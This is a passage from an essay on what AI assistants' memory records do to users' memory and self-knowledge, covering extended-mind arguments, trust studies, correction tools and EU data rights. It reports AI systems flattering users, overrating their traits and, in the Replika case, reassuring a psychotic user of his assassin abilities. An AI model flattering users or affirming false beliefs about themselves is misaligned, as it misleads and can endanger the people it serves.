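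Otto looks things up in his notebook himself, but software selects the entries that Helen's assistant uses. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) discuss a similar case, in which a person called George retrieves information for Otto. They suggest that the information could perhaps still count as Otto's if George were responding to a request or anticipating what Otto needed. An assistant does both. The paper is mainly about whether a language model's own database could extend the model, and its authors don't all agree on how much it matters who starts the search.

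Many people probably do automatically endorse what their assistant tells them about themselves, as Chen and Molina's interviews suggest. Someone who learns to check entries before believing them will be better informed, but their record will fit the automatic endorsement condition less well. Michaelian's point helps a defender here, because people sometimes doubt their own memories too.

Past endorsement is the hardest condition to meet, because ChatGPT writes nearly all its entries without being asked and most users have probably never approved them. Some of these entries can still meet it. Helen endorsed her reason for leaving the half-marathon when she typed it, even if she never saw the entry, but she never endorsed the software's guess that she enjoys running. If consolidation merges the two into a description of a runner caring for a parent, she has endorsed only part of that description.

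Defenders have several replies:

- **The condition may be unnecessary.** Clark and Chalmers suggest that one could drop it and consider only how a person uses the information now.
- **Human memory would often fail it.** Nobody approves the memory of a rainy bus ride before the brain stores it.
- **Someone else can do the writing.** Clark and Chalmers say that a secretary could hold some of a person's beliefs, and secretaries write many notes that their employers never read.
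- **AI may call for a different condition.** Feng and Liu (2025), in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, propose that for personalised AI, what matters should no longer be that a person chose to record something, but that the AI constructs an account of what the person believes and wants. They tested the idea on data that included five years of continuous audio recordings.

Clark expects AI to extend people's minds. In an interview quoted on Stephen Downes's website, he says that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core", or biological part of a person, already knows. He thinks people will get used to this as they use "more personalized A.I.". On this view, an entry that Helen has never seen might still be part of her memory if it fits closely enough with what she knows and does.

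Dropping past endorsement, however, has the awkward consequence that Helen could believe an entry in her record before reading it, perhaps by months, even if an attacker planted it or the assistant invented it. This would happen if she used the record constantly and would accept the entry on reading it. Clark and Chalmers raise a similar puzzle about tampering with Otto's notebook but don't settle it. Feng and Liu's proposal makes the difficulty worse because its criterion relies on an AI's account of what someone believes. That account can be wrong, so the criterion needs some way to allow for mistakes.

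It might be better to require that an entry trace back to something the person experienced, said or did. This would keep Helen's withdrawal from the race and exclude the invented museum. But it would also exclude some mistakes that everyone accepts as part of a person's own memory, such as the yield sign that people remember only because a question mentioned it. No simple rule about origins seems to give the right answer in every case.

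Given how assistants work now, the case for counting a whole record as part of its owner's memory is weak. The case is much stronger for some entries, especially those that record what the owner said and that the owner regularly relies on. Most people's records probably contain few such entries, but someone in Deacon Jones's position might have hundreds.

### What depends on the answer

If the record is separate from Helen's memory, the entry about the dietitian is testimony, something she learned from another source. When she repeats the story to her brother, she is passing on bad information. He can ask why she trusted the assistant, and the company that made it may share the blame. If the record is part of her memory, she has misremembered, and the mistake is hers just as Twin Otto's is his. But Twin Otto wrote down the wrong street himself, while a model wrote the entry about the dietitian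 and Helen had no chance to correct it, so calling the error hers seems unfair.

The answer also affects how much a person can confirm by checking the record. If Helen vaguely recalls a dietitian and then finds one mentioned in her record, she may feel that two sources agree. On the extended view, she has only compared one part of her memory with another. Even if the record is separate from her memory, it adds no independent support when the entry came from something she told the assistant.

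Heersmink and Carter describe Carter's argument that external memory can be more secure than memory in the brain. Someone who hears that a journal's deadline is 13 April will probably forget it unless they rehearse it or connect it with other things they know. A phone stores the date without that effort, and a night of drinking won't erase it. The argument works for a date that the person typed into a calendar, but less well for one that an assistant may have stored wrongly or not at all.

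Whether a record is part of a person's memory could affect how serious it is to alter or destroy it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Clowes mentions a paper by Carter and Orestis Palermos on whether stealing a smartphone might be closer to assault than to theft. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the extended mind would mean for a legal right to have one's mind protected. If the right covered an assistant's record, deleting someone's past chats could count as injuring that person, even if they could easily replace the phone.

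On that view, Google's accidental deletion of Timeline data would have damaged some people's memories as well as their files. Ordinary maintenance would also be hard to justify, because a company that rewrites users' summaries in the background would be altering their minds. An email about new terms, like the one Cloud-Otto didn't read, would hardly count as permission.

People can treat such interference as serious without accepting the extended mind thesis. Breaking someone's wheelchair is worse than breaking an armchair of the same price, because the owner depends on the wheelchair to get around. Likewise, losing ten years of notes would harm Deacon Jones far more than losing a list of restaurant preferences would harm Helen, whether or not his notes are literally part of his memory.

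## What the record does to self-knowledge

Deacon Jones relies on his notes for basic facts about his own life. Most people don't need notes for that, but a record can still change what they believe about themselves. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, separates three things that "self-knowledge" can cover: the facts people know about themselves, such as where they were born; their understanding of those facts, or how they interpret what they did and why; and their self-narrative, the story they tell about who they are and who they are becoming.

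Helen knows that she withdrew from a half-marathon in May. She thinks she did it for her father, although a less kind interpretation is that she hadn't trained enough and welcomed the excuse. In her self-narrative, it is another time she put her family first. A record could be accurate about the race and still change her interpretation or her self-narrative.

Entries often mix fact with interpretation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* gives an example in which ChatGPT had stored that a user relied heavily on its advice because they had little money and limited access to their doctors. Someone could check the user's access to doctors, but "relies heavily" is a judgment.

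### Whether a record can help make someone who they are

The philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as unfolding stories, in which each event makes sense partly through the others. They needn't write the story down or even put it into words. But it has to fit the facts, so a person who believes she is Marie Antoinette doesn't become her.

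Galen Strawson objects that many people, himself included, don't experience their lives as stories and are no worse off for it. Schechtman can reply that she only requires an implicit sense of how the parts of one's life fit together. That makes her view easier to accept, but it makes it less clear why this sense should count as a story.

In *Distributed selves*, Heersmink (2017) combines the narrative view with the extended mind. He argues that if external information can be part of someone's autobiographical memory, and autobiographical memory makes up the self over time, then the information can be part of the self too. He concludes that other people should not interfere with that information.

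Adams and Aizawa's objection to the extended mind applies here too. Helen's brother could remind her of a dozen childhood holidays without becoming part of her. A list of entries also isn't a story. Osler's earlier paper *Narrative Railroading* (2024) follows the philosopher Peter Goldie, who says that making a narrative means selecting events, connecting them and adding feeling and judgment. A ChatGPT profile written in prose does some of this, but Helen didn't write it and may never have read it. Heersmink's claim seems most plausible for records that people consult and use in their own accounts of their lives.

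The arguments below don't depend on his claim, because a record could improve or damage what Helen knows about herself even if it is no more a part of her than a newspaper is.

### What a record can correct

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to misremember what they expected, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Helen's father recovered, and by December she may believe she was always fairly confident he would. If she wrote to her assistant in May that she was afraid he would never come home, rereading that message could correct her memory. It might also change her understanding of why she was so short with her brother that week.

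For this to work, the record must preserve what she said at the time. If the assistant has since rewritten its summary to say that she supported her father through a brief illness, the summary contains the same hindsight as her memory. She would also have to believe the message, but most of the Challenger students whose stories had changed preferred the new version to their own handwritten accounts.

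Records can also reveal patterns that nobody could track unaided. Osler describes women who logged their symptoms in an app, which helped their doctors diagnose endometriosis, a painful condition that doctors often miss. The app had a narrow purpose, and the women entered the data deliberately. An assistant's record is patchier, so it may be a poor guide to how often something happened.

The philosopher Anna Bortolan argues that digital records can steady people whose mood distorts their view of themselves. Someone with depression may be unable to recall a fuller sense of who they are, even though their photographs, posts and diaries still contain evidence of it. Osler's example is a mood tracker showing that earlier low periods passed after a few weeks, which could help someone believe the present one will pass too.

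Bortolan's case is based on argument rather than a trial. It also depends on a balanced record, and an accurate record can still be unbalanced. A mood tracker logs good days as well as bad ones, but people mostly bring assistants their problems. Someone who opens their memory page while depressed might find an accurate record of two years of insomnia, debt and quarrels. Because of their mood, they might also take the better entries as proof that they used to be happy and have ruined everything.

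### False clarity

Understanding something usually comes with a pleasant feeling of clarity. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out that people can have this feeling without any understanding, and that they tend to stop inquiring once they have it. He thinks numbers are especially good at producing it. A step count gives a clear answer to how fit someone is, but as he says, "step counts are not the same as health".

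Osler extends Nguyen's argument to self-tracking. A device's owner may gradually come to think of fitness or productivity in terms of what the device can measure. Kindness, patience and courage are hard to measure, so the owner may stop considering them.

An assistant's entries are mostly words, but a short phrase can have the same effect. If Helen wonders why she dreads a colleague's party and reads "The user is introverted", she may accept that as the answer and never consider that she dislikes the colleague. This can happen even when the entry is true, because Helen could be introverted and still be wrong about why she dreads the party. A perfectly accurate record would therefore not remove the risk, and it might make the neat answer more convincing.

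Like an assistant's record, friends and horoscopes offer people neat answers about themselves, and such answers are sometimes right. No study seems to have tested whether people reflect less on themselves after reading what an assistant has stored about them.

### Doubting a memory that was right

Gaslighting is a sustained attempt to make someone distrust their own mind. Regina Fabry uses the term "narrative gaslighting" for attacks on a person's ability to tell their own story. According to Osler, the gaslighter may dispute what happened, how the person interprets it, or whether they are using the right concept, for example by denying that a partner's behavior counts as "abuse".

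Osler thinks devices can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. A phone may set years of family Christmas photographs to sentimental music and leave out the angry faces, making the family look warmer than it was. She imagines someone losing confidence in their memories of an abusive relationship because the stored pictures show only love and care. An assistant's record could also do this through omission. If someone asked for help with holiday plans and a partner's birthday presents but never mentioned the shouting, the record would describe an affectionate couple.

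This probably shouldn't count as gaslighting, since Fabry's account involves malice and a phone has none, but the owner's loss of confidence would be just as real.

The argument applies to both facts and understanding, but only if the record is false or one-sided. The photographs in Osler's example are all genuine, so accuracy alone does not prevent the harm. The argument would fail if the record were accurate, balanced and complete, because any doubt it raised about a memory would be justified.

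Studies of external search point towards the opposite error. The people in Ward's experiments became too confident in their own memory, and Hamilton and Yao (2018), in *Cognitive offloading and the extended digital self*, suggest that relying on search may distort how people understand their memory. The same person could make both errors, taking credit for remembering what the record helped them recall, then distrusting their memory when the record contradicts it.

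### Being steered towards a past self

Osler uses "narrative railroading" for cases where people have fewer options in constructing their own stories. In gaming, a game master railroads the players by leaving them only one way through the story. Narrative railroading comes in degrees, and she accepts that every story is railroaded a little, since people learn from their culture what a life story should look like.

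Other people can railroad someone at each of Goldie's three steps. Suppose a family keeps retelling a child's tantrums and never mentions the child's kindness. They connect the tantrums with a parent's anxiety, as if the child had caused it, and they laugh about the tantrums in a way that makes the child ashamed. The child may grow up believing that they were the problem. This can happen without anyone meaning harm and without the child losing confidence in their own memory. Osler distinguishes railroading from gaslighting on the grounds that people who are railroaded may even feel surer of who they are.

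An assistant could use Helen's running to railroad her. Because its record describes her as a runner, it suggests an autumn race when she asks how to feel less tired. She enters and asks about training, which gives it more evidence that she is a runner. The writer Eli Pariser, whom Osler quotes, called this kind of feedback "an endless you-loop". An outdated entry would make the steering worse, but the steering can happen even if every entry is true, because it comes from using someone's past to choose what to offer them next. The argument mainly concerns self-narrative.

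Bortolan is less worried about this, because people decide what to upload to their profiles. Osler replies that platforms choose what users see and add material of their own. Her point applies more strongly to assistants, which write most of their entries without being asked, although users who find those entries can usually delete them.

Osler concedes that people can reject a story that a device suggests, although she thinks an unmet step target is harder to dismiss than her mother calling her lazy, because the number looks objective. She also concedes that constraints can help, and that a slightly flattering story about being fit may make someone happier and more active. Helen may simply like running, so whether she has been harmed depends on whether she would have preferred something else if it had come up. This makes railroading hard to detect, and so far the case that it happens consists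 of argument and examples.

### Letting the assistant tell the story

Eleanor Byrne uses the term "narrative deference" for cases in which a person has less authority than someone else over an experience central to their own life story. It can happen when an illness or trauma leaves someone with gaps in their memory and a relative has to tell them what took place.

Osler doesn't think a chatbot can fill such gaps, because it wasn't there. She worries instead that people will defer to its interpretations, since they treat it partly as a person to talk to and partly as an impartial machine. If it calls someone brave for raising a difficult subject at work, they may adopt a judgment they wouldn't have made themselves. Unlike the chatbots she describes, an assistant with a long record can also supply events that its user has forgotten.

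People are often right to defer to the record on facts. If Helen's record has the hospital dates from her own messages, she should probably believe it over her memory. Deferring to its interpretations is riskier, because accurate dates give her no reason to trust the assistant's view of her motives. Yet the more often she finds the dates correct, the more readily she may accept the interpretations too, so a perfectly accurate record could increase deference. Whether that would be bad depends partly on how much it matters that people work out their own stories, which is a question about autonomy that measuring accuracy can't answer.

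Osler also raises the opposite danger, that users have too much control. If a woman wrongly describes herself as the quiet one, her sister will object, while a chatbot tends to agree. In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail for trying to break into Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed that he was a trained assassin, and his chatbot companion on the app Replika had reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis. His case is extreme, but an assistant's memory could reinforce milder false beliefs that people hold about themselves. If someone tells an assistant that they have always been the generous one in the family, it may store the claim and repeat it a year later, when it will sound like independent confirmation.

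### The value of forgetting

Osler describes the reverse of Bortolan's example. Someone who was depressed for many years and is now well has kept diaries, artwork and mood logs from the whole period. The record may make it harder for them to form a new story in which they are happy. She suggests that people sometimes need parts of their past to fade.

A perfect record does least to answer this argument, since the harm grows as the record becomes more detailed. Only this argument is consistent with the record giving people more knowledge, because the objection is that more knowledge is not always good for them. It can also be made into an argument about knowledge, because ten years of accurate entries about depression could outweigh three good months and give both the person and the assistant a wrong idea of what the person is like now.

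Fading is different from deletion. Osler mentions putting reminders of a past relationship in a shoebox under the bed, where they stay available but she no longer sees them every morning. An assistant, unlike a shoebox, may bring up the past without being asked. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is the nearest equivalent to the shoebox, and unlike deletion, it leaves the original source in place for someone who later changes their mind.

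People may also want to forget what they ought to remember. A man who treated his former wife badly might find it much easier to form a new story about the marriage without the messages that show how he behaved. Forgetting would help him feel better, but he would know himself less well and perhaps be a worse partner to the next person.

### How people react to descriptions of themselves

Most of the arguments above hold only if people believe a machine's descriptions of them. Experiments suggest that they often do, even when the descriptions have no basis.

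*Dice in the Black Box* (2018) describes 12 people who wrote while a meter supposedly read their mood from their words. The meter moved at random. They still found it slightly accurate, although many had tested it as they wrote. Many made excuses for it when it didn't match how they felt, and some wrote as if it could detect a real mood that their words didn't show.

In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), 64 people received feedback from a sensor that measured electrical activity in their skin. The researchers presented the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without interpretation. The labels influenced how people judged their own emotions. Some people overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had access to something they didn't.

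In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in sham astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game. The participants then received invented predictions about how they would behave as investors, attributed to AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants got flattering predictions and half got unflattering ones.

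In the researchers' statistical model, flattering AI predictions had a baseline validity rating of 5.10 out of 7. Predictions from astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while those from personality psychology scored about the same as AI. People who did better on measures of analytical thinking were no less likely to find the AI prediction valid. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower, so people were readier to accept flattering ones.

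These results fit the Barnum effect, which *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines as the tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as uniquely true of oneself. ChatGPT's entry about a user's fear of failure would fit many people, so the user's agreement with it is weak evidence that the assistant has identified anything distinctive about them.

Still, Lee's participants were judging predictions about the future, which they couldn't check against memory. People resist more when they have something to compare. In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatches, users trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain how they felt. But readings worse than they expected sometimes worried them, and a few people in distress felt dismissed when the reading was better. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), which summarises earlier research, adds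 that the effect of such feedback depends on whether people think it reflects their own character or outside causes, such as a software update. An assistant's entries are explicitly about the user, so most people will probably take them to reflect their character.

The 20 employees in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* had both their own memories and quoted evidence to judge by. Their self-ratings on 92 questions about how they communicate matched the AI's exactly only 24% of the time. In 411 reviews of broader traits, they rejected the AI's view 142 times, adopted it 31 times and settled on a compromise 42 times. They therefore changed their self-ratings in about 18% of reviews. (The paper's separate figure of 24% for compromises doesn't match these counts.)

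Some of those changes may have been gains in self-knowledge, but others may have been responses to flattery. The AI tended to overrate desirable traits. On a five-point scale, it rated participants' preciseness an average of 1.69 points higher than they rated it themselves. One participant who revised a rating upwards said, "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". The AI also gave the lowest score for traits such as anger when it found no examples, and some participants took this as confirmation that they were never angry. All the evidence came from work, where people may hide their anger, so the lack of examples was weak evidence of what they were like at home.

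### People reading their own AI memories and journals

Few studies have looked at people reading what an assistant had stored about them. In *Biased or Personalized?*, 14 of the 20 participants had saved ChatGPT memories to review. They were more concerned about privacy, and about whether ChatGPT should keep the entries, than about accuracy. The only entry that alarmed one participant was their date of birth. Another had a website that ChatGPT had filled in from the information it had about them. They found the structure useful, but not the writing, because it didn't feel like them. The researchers asked about accuracy and appropriateness, so it is unclear whether reading the entries changed how anyone saw themselves.

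After an AI reworded their thoughts, participants in *Rewriting the Self* rated the text an average of 1.29 points lower on a five-point scale for how well it represented their current self. They rated it higher for how well it represented the person they wanted to be. Many edited the text to tone down its assertive or overly positive language. A description of the person someone hopes to become might encourage them, but it would mislead them if they later read it as a record of how they had felt.

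AI journals show a similar mixture. *Watching AI Think* (2026) summarises research on two of them. ExploreSelf asks users questions based on what they write, and they reported deep engagement and insight. DiaryMate helps people revisit an experience from several perspectives, but its users may rely too heavily on the model's words to describe their emotions. Asking questions leaves more of the interpretation to the person. But Nguyen warns about this feeling of insight, so users' reports can't establish whether they understood themselves any better.

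In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) reject the idea that AI replaces introspection. They say that people who ask ChatGPT to describe them interpret the answer, argue with it, edit it and show it to friends, and through this reflect on who they are. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how many people respond this actively. It also applies best to descriptions that people ask for, because users can't argue with a background entry they have never seen, even if it affects the advice they get.

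No published study seems to have followed people for months or years to see whether an assistant's record changes the stories they tell about themselves. Railroading and narrative deference therefore remain plausible predictions, as does Bortolan's hope that a record can steady someone through depression.

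## How far to trust the record, and how to check it

A record can improve or damage what people know about themselves, depending partly on how readily they believe it. Calibrated trust means being as confident in a source as its accuracy warrants. If nine in ten of an assistant's entries about dates are right, a user with calibrated trust would be about 90% confident in any one of them, and would look for more evidence before relying on a date that mattered. The same user would be less confident in entries about plans, which go out of date, and less still in entries about motives, rather than trusting the whole record equally.

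### Learning how reliable an assistant is

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how far to trust an assistant by using it. Students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot running on GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The chatbot argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others.

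In the third of the four experiments, the fifth question was one that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the 203 students who talked to the chatbot gave up their correct answer.

| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
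| Students never learned the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers trusted the unreliable chatbot much less than the reliable one. Among those who didn't learn them, the difference in trust was not statistically significant (second row). In an earlier experiment without feedback, the chatbot persuaded about 90% of students on a final question they were unsure about, regardless of how reliable it had been.

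The students in that 67% abandoned an answer they had been sure of, partly because they had come to trust the chatbot. A run of correct hospital dates could likewise make Helen more willing to accept a wrong entry.

Jones and colleagues think feedback is often missing outside the laboratory. People mostly ask about things they don't know, the results of advice can come late and have several causes, and some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer. Most of these problems also apply to questions about one's own past. Helen asks when her father went into hospital because she has forgotten, and nobody will tell her afterwards whether the assistant got it right.

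She can check entries herself against emails, bank statements and her own messages, but she would need many checks to learn much. If 14% of her entries were wrong, she would have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes in 20 entries picked at random (0.86²⁰). To rule out an error rate of 5% with the same confidence, she would need to check about 60 random entries and find no mistakes. Checking only the things she remembers well would be easier, but she has probably mentioned those most often, so the assistant may be unusually accurate about them.

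People know their own lives better than they know physics, which should make them harder to mislead about their own past. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they found that students who were right were harder to mislead the more confident they were. But the researchers' model still predicted that the chatbot would mislead 60% of those who were 90% confident.

### When an assistant admits a mistake

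In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the mistake. All three corrections changed people's beliefs by about the same amount. But people rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than when the correction came from Dr. Kerry (4.79) or the web page (4.76).

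The paper reports no trust rating from before the mistake, so it is unclear whether Drew's own correction preserved trust, restored it or raised it. The study also lasted only one session and was about health facts, not anyone's memories.

The researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction, so neither was evidence of whether Drew could learn. One participant nevertheless said the correction showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Similarly, an assistant that tells Helen "You're right, I had that wrong" may just be agreeing with her. She would learn more by asking the same question in a new chat a week later, to see whether the correction lasted.

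### When the record and memory disagree

Suppose Helen remembers that her brother was not at the hospital the day their father was admitted, but an entry in the record places him there. Exactly one of the two is right. Let *r* be the probability that the record is right about this kind of fact, and *m* the probability that her memory is. Assume that the two make mistakes independently, and that she has no other reason to think either answer more likely.

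They can disagree in two ways. The record is right and her memory wrong with probability *r*(1 − *m*), and her memory is right and the record wrong with probability *m*(1 − *r*). When they disagree, the probability that the record is right is therefore:

*r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *r*)]

If *r* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.75, this probability is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075), or 0.75. Helen should still believe the record, but with less confidence than the 0.9 she would have if she remembered nothing. If the record and her memory agree, the probability that both are right is 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.025), or about 0.96.

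The answer changes a great deal with the kind of fact. The figures for *r* and *m* in this table are only illustrations.

| Kind of fact | *r* | *m* | Record is right if they disagree | Both are right if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of a memorable day | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| A detail she barely noticed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whether she took a trip she had planned | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

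Models often got the status of plans wrong after several rewrites, while people seldom forget whether they went abroad. If Helen and the record disagree about whether she took the trip, she should nearly always trust her own memory.

The value of *m* is hard to know because confidence is a poor guide to it, as the Challenger students showed. If Helen believes her memory is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 75%, she will calculate that the record has only a 32% chance of being right. She will side with her memory, although the record is right in three out of four such disagreements.

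Agreement between her memory and the record raises her confidence to 0.96 only if her memory doesn't come from the record. If she read the entry last month and rebuilt her memory from it, the match adds no evidence and her confidence should stay at 0.9. She can't easily tell whether this has happened. Writing down what she remembers before she opens the record would at least keep that day's reading from influencing her. A message her brother sent from the hospital would be better evidence than her memory or the record.

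Debating the question with the assistant is probably a bad way to settle it. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students to adopt a wrong answer, compared with 17% for a single message that gave the answer without reasons.

### Memory pages and corrections

The simplest remedy is to let people see and correct what the assistant has stored. In ChatGPT's memory summary, users can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct it. OpenAI says some plans also offer a version history for saved memories. Gemini's new page also shows past changes, according to Keverenge. A history could help Helen see when "planned to go" became "went", if it keeps the old wording.

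These pages show only part of what an assistant can use, and correcting one entry may leave copies of the error, and conclusions drawn from it, elsewhere. Corrections also don't always last. *Before Bringing It Up* describes a user's role-play story in which a character's grades improved over about two years, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student.

Users can also write entries themselves. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example. The model doesn't have to guess at an entry like this, but the user still has to update it after buying a car.

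Users can also set rules about what the assistant may store, such as "Do not retain the user's health information". Goel and colleagues tested rules like this by adding a filter to their prototype, MilaMem. With the filter on, MilaMem later recalled at most 15.6% of the prohibited facts. It also lost about the same share of the permitted facts, so someone who used such a rule to keep an illness private might find gaps in unrelated parts of the record.

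No published study seems to have counted how often people review their entries or correct them. The nearest figures concern requests to store something:

- In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 25 of the 80 participants made at least one request, and requests preceded 4% of entries.
- *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* attributes 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates to direct commands.
- Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found signs of a request behind only 0.6% of 12,112 entries from 766 users.

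The three studies used different methods, which may explain some of the gap, but all suggest that people rarely manage their records deliberately. Correcting an entry takes more effort than asking for one because the user has to find the mistake first. However, a mistake that causes trouble gives people a stronger reason to act, so corrections could be more common than these figures imply.

The 18 people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* generally wanted to review, edit and delete what an assistant remembered. But one, an AI researcher, had never used the memory feature, and another wasn't sure it existed. A page for reviewing memories will do little for users like these if they have to visit it on their own.

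### Links back to the original words

An answer is easier to check when it links to its source, because the user doesn't have to search for the evidence. ChatGPT sometimes shows "Sources" below a reply, which can include a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email. Users can open a source, and in some cases correct it, delete it or mark it as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the reply.

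A link helps Helen check an entry if it opens her message of 14 May, because she can compare the entry with her own words. A link to a saved memory only shows her the entry again. Liu and Zhao found that a cited passage may not fully support the entry, so even a link to a chat can mislead. She also can't check the entry this way if she has deleted the chat.

*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes storing a source, a time and a sensitivity score with every memory, along with a trace of why the software kept or dropped it. The design did well in 300 simulated runs, but these measured qualities such as coherence and privacy, not whether a person could use the traces to find a false entry.

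### A log that the software can't rewrite

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the assistant work from notes it can rewrite and keep a separate log of the original exchanges that it can only add to. The software corrects the notes by periodically comparing them with the log. This would reverse drift like that in the paper's example, where "I like mild spicy food" gradually becomes "loves very spicy food", until the assistant recommends wings made with ghost peppers.

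They also argue mathematically that regular repairs limit how much error can build up. Suppose each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*. After *T* rewrites without repair, the total could reach *Tε*. If the software repairs the notes every *N* rewrites, the total can't exceed about *Nε* plus any error the repair leaves. For notes rewritten daily and repaired weekly, the limit after a year would be about 7*ε* plus that remaining error, instead of 365*ε*.

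This result assumes that repair works, but the paper includes no experiments testing that. Zhang and Lin's puzzle study offers some indirect support, because GPT-5.4's notes stayed useful when it wrote them from all the original material at once. The paper's measure of drift is also weak for personal records. It compares embeddings, and "planned to go to Singapore" and "went to Singapore" could have very similar embeddings even though they differ on what matters most, whether the trip happened.

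Lam and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Checking every change takes time. Their design also rejects new information that contradicts protected facts, so it might refuse a real change such as a new address. And a log can't correct a date that Helen entered incorrectly.

A log that nobody can alter also conflicts with deletion, a problem that MilaMem's raw log already has. Personal records might be better kept in a log that the software can't edit but the owner can delete from. Owners would also need access to the log, because one that only the assistant can read gives them no independent check.

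### Labels for guesses, suggestions and limits

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of an AI companion, recommends that memory pages separate what users said from what the system inferred, and passing states from lasting preferences. If "The user enjoys running" were labelled "Inferred from a question about running shoes", Helen could see how little evidence there was for it. The study also suggests letting users mark an event as completed. It didn't test these recommendations.

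The best evidence for labels comes from Chen and colleagues' experiments with the personal agents that treated ignored suggestions as agreed. Recording whether the user had accepted each suggestion greatly improved a model's decisions. The experiments also suggest that labels should cover revisions and limits. One agent, Hermes, still held the old version of a revised agreement in 27% to 47% of cases. When OpenJarvis, the other agent, stored a proposal that had limits, it preserved them in only 4% to 11% of cases. Someone who had agreed to let an agent decline invitations during a family illness could therefore find it still declining them months later.

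But a model usually has to assign the label, and it can get the label wrong as easily as the entry. A second model may not catch the errors, since the small models that Liu and Zhao tried accepted most of the unsupported entries. A confidence score would help only if testing had shown that, for example, about 80% of the entries marked "80% likely" were right. Lita's scores never changed, so they would not have helped users distinguish reliable entries from unreliable ones.

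### Warnings and personal copies

General warnings are easy to add but probably weak. Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically, yet many still followed its wrong advice. They didn't test a group without the warning, so the warning may have helped somewhat. A label on a doubtful entry may work better, because it resembles the specific warnings that helped in the word-list experiments.

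The assistant's software can't change copies that people keep themselves. Helen could export her chats every few months and save the memory summary at the same time. Comparing two summaries would show what had changed, and the chats would show whether she had said anything to justify it. An export may also be useful if she moves to another assistant. Gemini, for example, can import a chat history as a ZIP file, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

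An exported copy keeps the record's mistakes and creates a new privacy risk. Garimella found ChatGPT entries containing a database username and password, and others listing people's medicines with exact doses, so a copy kept on a laptop is safer if it is encrypted. For the few facts that matter most, such as a bad reaction to a drug, the original letter or a note written on the day is easier to check than thousands of exported messages.

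### Legal rights in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, regardless of the controls a company offers. Article 15 lets them obtain a copy, and the company normally has a month to respond. Helen could use this right, as the participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* did, and compare each entry with the message that came before it.

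The right very probably covers inferred entries too. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and in *Nowak* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice held that this can include opinions and assessments. "The user is introverted" should therefore count when it is attached to Helen's account, even if she never said it. An entry can relate to the account holder even when its text identifies nobody. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* classed only 28% of entries as containing personal data, but that figure comes from GPT-4o judging the text of the entries.

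Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. Correction works best for facts. Helen could prove a hospital date wrong with a discharge letter, but she would find it much harder to prove that she isn't introverted. Adding a statement may be more useful for an interpretation, since it would put her own view next to the model's description.

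Article 20, on portability, is narrower. It lets people get a computer-readable copy of data they have "provided" and pass it to another company, if the processing is automated and based on their consent or a contract. In their guidance, European regulators interpret "provided" to include data that a service observes as people use it, but not what the company infers from that data. Helen could therefore take her messages to another company, but the guess that she enjoys running would probably be covered only by the right of access. The messages are more useful than the guess for checking the record.

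Other people mentioned in the record are less protected in practice. Garimella found identifying details about someone other than the user in 5.8% of entries, including children's names and doctors' recommendations, and argues that these people cannot know about the entries or ask for them to be deleted. In principle, the GDPR protects Helen's father as well as Helen. But he would first have to learn that her assistant had stored something about his illness, and the company would then have to find him in her account.
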